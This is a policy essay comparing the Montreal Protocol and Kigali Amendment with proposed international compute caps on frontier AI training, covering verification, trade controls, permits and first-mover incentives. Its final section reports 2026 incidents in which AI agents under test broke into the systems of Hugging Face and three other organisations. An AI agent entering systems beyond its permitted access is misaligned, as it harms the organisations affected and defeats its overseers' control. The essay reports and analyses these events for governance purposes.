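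Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit on compute should end. The paper assumes the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used in a training run. It examines eight treaty cases, including the ozone treaties, and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

Finke borrows the two stages of the ozone treaties, a framework convention first and binding limits later, but argues that AI develops too fast for governments to put off the limits. Under the proposal, governments would start with the cap and spend the next five years setting up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. If they couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could leave at four months' notice, roughly the time one developer took to build a leading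 data centre. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, and no state has ever left it.

The ozone treaties offer little guidance on relaxing a limit, because their parties have spent decades tightening limits. A refrigerator maker that has switched to isobutane has no reason to want CFCs back, but an AI company under a compute cap would probably still want to train larger models, and would lobby to end the cap.

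### Writers who doubt that the lessons transfer

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about AI with broadly human abilities, argues that most shared problems, such as overfishing and climate change, become easier to solve with time because they eventually do enough visible damage to make cooperation attractive. With AI, the post argues, the damage may come too late to prompt cooperation, and a country that breaks an agreement stands to gain far more. The Kigali Amendment weakens the point about visible damage, since governments accepted limits on HFCs without seeing any damage from them. But it does not address the greater incentive to break an agreement, because no country expected to gain lasting power over others by using more refrigerant.

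In an online discussion of *What AI governance can learn from climate*, a reader who works on climate agreed with many of the parallels but doubted that anyone could act on them. The author replied with three suggestions. Governments should make tests of dangerous AI abilities legally binding, because the Montreal Protocol worked by giving policymakers specific indicators. They should also make it costly to leave an agreement, as the Protocol's trade rules did. Campaigners should work through existing political channels.

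The HFC case best supports the last suggestion and gives weaker support to the others. Most governments joined Kigali long before its trade ban takes effect. The Protocol's indicators were also less scientific than the author implies, since governments agreed on the first CFC cut before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole.

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* identifies three obstacles to governing AI: the power of private companies, governments' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the failure of global bodies to solve shared problems such as climate change. The Protocol's members faced versions of the first two, since they had to deal with powerful chemical companies and feared that production would move abroad. These two obstacles therefore do not by themselves rule out an agreement, but the way members dealt with them depended on features of the refrigerant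 market that AI may not share.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, cites precedents for its articles but cautions that a precedent shows that governments can carry out a plan, "not that it will be effective". The same caution applies to any use of precedents.

### What a limit on AI would count

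The table pairs each main part of the HFC agreement with its nearest equivalent for AI.

| HFC agreement | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CO2-equivalent | Compute used in training | Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute |
| Few HFC producers | Few makers of advanced chips | Chips last for years, and anyone holding a trained model can copy it |
| Trade ban | Controls on chip exports | The leading countries are already rivals in chips |
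| Substitute refrigerants | Single-purpose or more controllable AI | No safer product yet does most of the same work |
| Multilateral Fund | Shared access to AI and its benefits | Nobody can send a bill for a lost strategic advantage |
| Montreal Protocol | None with similar powers | Governments would have to build one |
| Air measurements | Watching data centres from outside | Outsiders can't see what the computers are doing |

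With compute, as with CO2-equivalent, governments can limit something they can count without first measuring the harm it does. Regulators could calculate compute from the number of chips in a data centre and how long they run, much as ozone offices calculate HFC consumption from factory and customs records.

A kilogram of HFC-134a traps as much heat in 2036 as in 2019, but a given amount of compute produces better AI as programmers improve their methods. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI developers need half as much compute each year to build a model of the same ability. A fixed limit on compute would then permit better models each year, and the same problem would arise at any rate of improvement.

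| Years after governments choose the limit | What a run at the original limit of 10²⁴ can achieve, compared with year 0 | Limit needed to hold ability at the year 0 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | As much as 2 times the compute | 5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | As much as 8 times the compute | 1.25 × 10²³ |
| 5 | As much as 32 times the compute | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 10 | As much as about 1,000 times the compute | About 10²¹ |

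The first proposal to limit HFCs under the Protocol came in 2009, and the first cuts followed in 2019. If an AI agreement took that long, negotiators would end up with a limit that allowed far more than they had intended at the start.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve. The Protocol's adjustment procedure would suit this, because it can tighten limits without a new round of ratification. But a lower limit is harder to enforce. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres above roughly that size. A single H100 could perform 10²¹ in the same time. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10²¹ would have to monitor individual machines, whereas the Protocol did not depend on inspecting individual refrigerators.

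Another difference is that Kigali caps a country's total HFC consumption, while most compute proposals cap each training run. A company could make any number of runs below the cap, or try to disguise one large run by splitting it between data centres. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to the HFC model, describing tradable permits for the compute used in the most advanced AI, with random audits and rising penalties. American companies already trade HFC allowances in a similar way.

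A permit scheme for compute would have to decide who gets the permits. Under the HFC rules, Chinese producers kept output high in 2020–2022 because their later quotas depended on it. Similarly, if governments announced that they would allocate compute according to past use, companies would have a reason to buy as many chips as they could before use was measured. Negotiators could avoid this by basing permits on years that had already passed, as Kigali did for developed countries, but latecomers would then object that the rule locked in the leaders' advantage.

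### Producers and trade

Advanced chips are a good place to apply a limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Chip production is at least as concentrated as HFC production, most of which is in China. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer to control compute because chips are physical objects and easier to track than algorithms or data.

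A cut in supply would affect AI differently, however. Refrigerant leaks, so users who can't buy more eventually run short, whereas chips keep working for years after the last delivery. A finished AI model doesn't wear out, and running one takes much less computing power than training it. A limit on new training would therefore leave existing models in use, and thieves or careless owners could spread copies to countries outside the agreement.

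Article 4's trade ban put pressure on outsiders partly because a country could regain its trade by complying. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary but not sufficient for buying restricted chips, because governments already restrict exports for other reasons, often because of rivalry between states. A country that expected to stay cut off even after joining would have much less reason to join. The United States and its allies could fix this by promising to sell chips to any certified country, but they would have to give up a tool they use against China.

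The proposed ban on goods made with uncertified AI would also be hard to apply. The Protocol's parties never managed to impose a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. A machine part designed with a banned AI model would likewise look like any other part. Trager and colleagues' aviation model avoids this difficulty because an airline's country of registration is public.

Trade pressure also depends on which countries belong to the agreement. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow one after another. If both the United States and China belonged, almost any outsider would struggle to get advanced chips. If either stayed out, it could supply other outsiders, and the ban might do more to divide the market than to bring countries in.

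### Safer products and payments

Kigali's negotiators could point to substitutes already on sale, such as HFO-1234yf and isobutane. AI has partial equivalents in single-purpose systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, and Hausenloy and colleagues would leave these alone. Such systems could replace general-purpose AI in some jobs, but customers buy general-purpose models largely because one product can do many jobs.

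For the rest, Hausenloy and colleagues hope for new designs whose limits engineers can predict. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet for these designs, and that none could compete with giving today's kind of model more computing power. They point out that unleaded petrol was also less competitive until governments restricted leaded petrol. The history of HFO-1234yf partly supports them, because European rules created most of its early market. But the gas worked before those rules took effect, and rules that help a working product spread can't guarantee that researchers will invent one.

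Restrictions can also steer inventors towards new risks. Phasing out CFCs created demand for HFCs, and a compute cap would create demand for methods that use computing power more efficiently. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that if the laboratory they propose found a way to achieve the same ability with smaller models and the method leaked, developers elsewhere could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable.

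The lack of a substitute also changes what companies want. DuPont and Honeywell expected to sell more of their newer gases under a limit. According to Finke, in a public discussion in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their companies would want a limit to bind their competitors, as DuPont did in 1986, but they have no replacement product to make up for the sales they would lose.

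Payments might work well for countries that do not develop advanced AI. The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues could give members access to safe AI and monitor AI companies for governments that lack the staff, much as the Multilateral Fund supports national ozone offices. Wasil and colleagues found that the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies already attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace", which would combine regulation at home with broad sharing of AI's benefits and restrictions on exports to non-members. The Protocol's members similarly combined limits, money and trade rules.

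An agreement on AI most needs to restrain the United States and China, and payments are unlikely to persuade either. The Fund can calculate a factory's incremental cost from the price of new machines, but the cost of giving up a lead in AI depends on future profits and military power, which nobody can price. The sums would also be much larger, since a single data centre of the largest kind costs more than all the funding the Fund has ever approved.

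### Institutions and detection

Kigali's negotiators had a working treaty to extend, but no body has comparable powers over AI. The current state of AI governance is therefore closest to the ozone negotiations of 1985–1987, when governments were still building the treaty system that Kigali later amended.

Governments can sometimes build institutions quickly. Trager and colleagues note that in 1944, 52 governments negotiated the treaty that created the international aviation agency in about a month. But they think the most powerful states agree less about AI than about aviation. Nearly every country wanted foreign aircraft to land safely, but some countries might use inspections of AI companies to learn their rivals' methods. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by leaving inspections in the leading countries to national regulators. This would protect secrets, but other members would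 have to trust those regulators' reports.

Trust of this kind has caused trouble in other treaties. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that had no inspections, until defectors exposed it. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, before international inspectors confirmed it. Outsiders can check HFC reports more easily, because they can measure HFCs in the air downwind without the producing country's permission.

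Outsiders can watch AI development too, though less completely. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big site and a lot of electricity, so satellites and power records can help find it. But the building looks the same whether its computers are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from inside or special features in the chips to tell the difference, and both require the owner's cooperation.

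The HFC-23 case suggests that good detection would not be enough for an AI agreement, since the parties have not required factory inspections despite the gap scientists measured between reported and actual emissions. Parties to an AI agreement would also have less time to respond, because developers can build a new data centre in months, whereas the CFC-11 violation lasted about five years before scientists announced it.

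### The advantage of moving first

The largest difference between refrigerants and AI is what a country might gain by breaking an agreement. A country that kept using HFCs saved some money on equipment. One that kept developing advanced AI while others stopped might gain a lasting economic or military lead, which would be worth more the better others complied. In the invented case of 101 states, each state's trade is worth 20 in total. A state that gained more than that by staying out would refuse to join whatever the others did, even if they all banned trade with it.

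Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal because they expect agreement on it to be slower and harder. This makes the plan more realistic but leaves a large gap. The same chips and many of the same models serve both civilian and military purposes, so a government could avoid the limits by moving a restricted project into its defence ministry.

Supporters of strict limits reply that if advanced AI could escape human control, the country that built it first would suffer along with everyone else and gain nothing by being first. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would see the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war. Hatz reports a similar argument about nuclear weapons, that the treaty against their spread became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The incentive to cheat therefore depends on how dangerous governments believe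 AI is, and they disagree.

There is no agreed description of the harm from AI. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide it into deliberate misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and damage to society as a whole. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. A cap on large training runs might reduce the chance of an uncontrollable system but do little about fraud or job losses caused by existing models.

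The Kigali negotiations suggest that governments with very different motives can still start on an agreement, because the governments there agreed on what to count. But they also all accepted that HFCs warm the climate, and by how much per kilogram. With AI, governments would also need a shared view of the danger to decide how low a limit should be and when to relax it.

The speed of AI development makes all these problems harder. Kigali's schedules run until 2047, and countries accepted them partly because the first steps were easy and they had years to prepare. If an AI agreement began with steps as easy, the technology might change before the agreement had any effect. Strict first steps would remove one of the main features that made Kigali acceptable.

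China's position is less certain than comparisons with the Cold War suggest. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, argues that many campaigners were wrong to see China as a permanent opponent of climate action. The HFC talks support this, since China resisted for years and then accepted the earlier timetable, though it still had time to expand production before its baseline was set. Finke estimates that Chinese AI models are about seven months behind American ones, so Beijing could see an equal cap as an attempt to keep it in second place, much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

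### The incidents and agreements of 2026

In 2026 some harm from AI became easier to see. In July, OpenAI was testing agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

On 25 September the US government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the dialogue set no limits on either country.

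The break-ins by AI agents have not yet led to binding limits, but a few months is too short to test whether visible harm is enough to produce them. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the first report of the ozone hole. The break-ins are also mainly an argument for better security and safer testing, and only indirectly for a cap on compute.

The weak response also fits the other two explanations for the Kigali Amendment, because holding back is expensive for the leading AI companies and governments have no treaty body through which to impose a limit. The events of 2026 don't show whether the response was weak for these reasons or because there was too little time. A dialogue without numerical limits is not necessarily a failure. The US–China statement of 2013 on HFCs had none, and binding limits followed three years later. But the two countries could adopt those limits through the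 Montreal Protocol, to which both already belonged.
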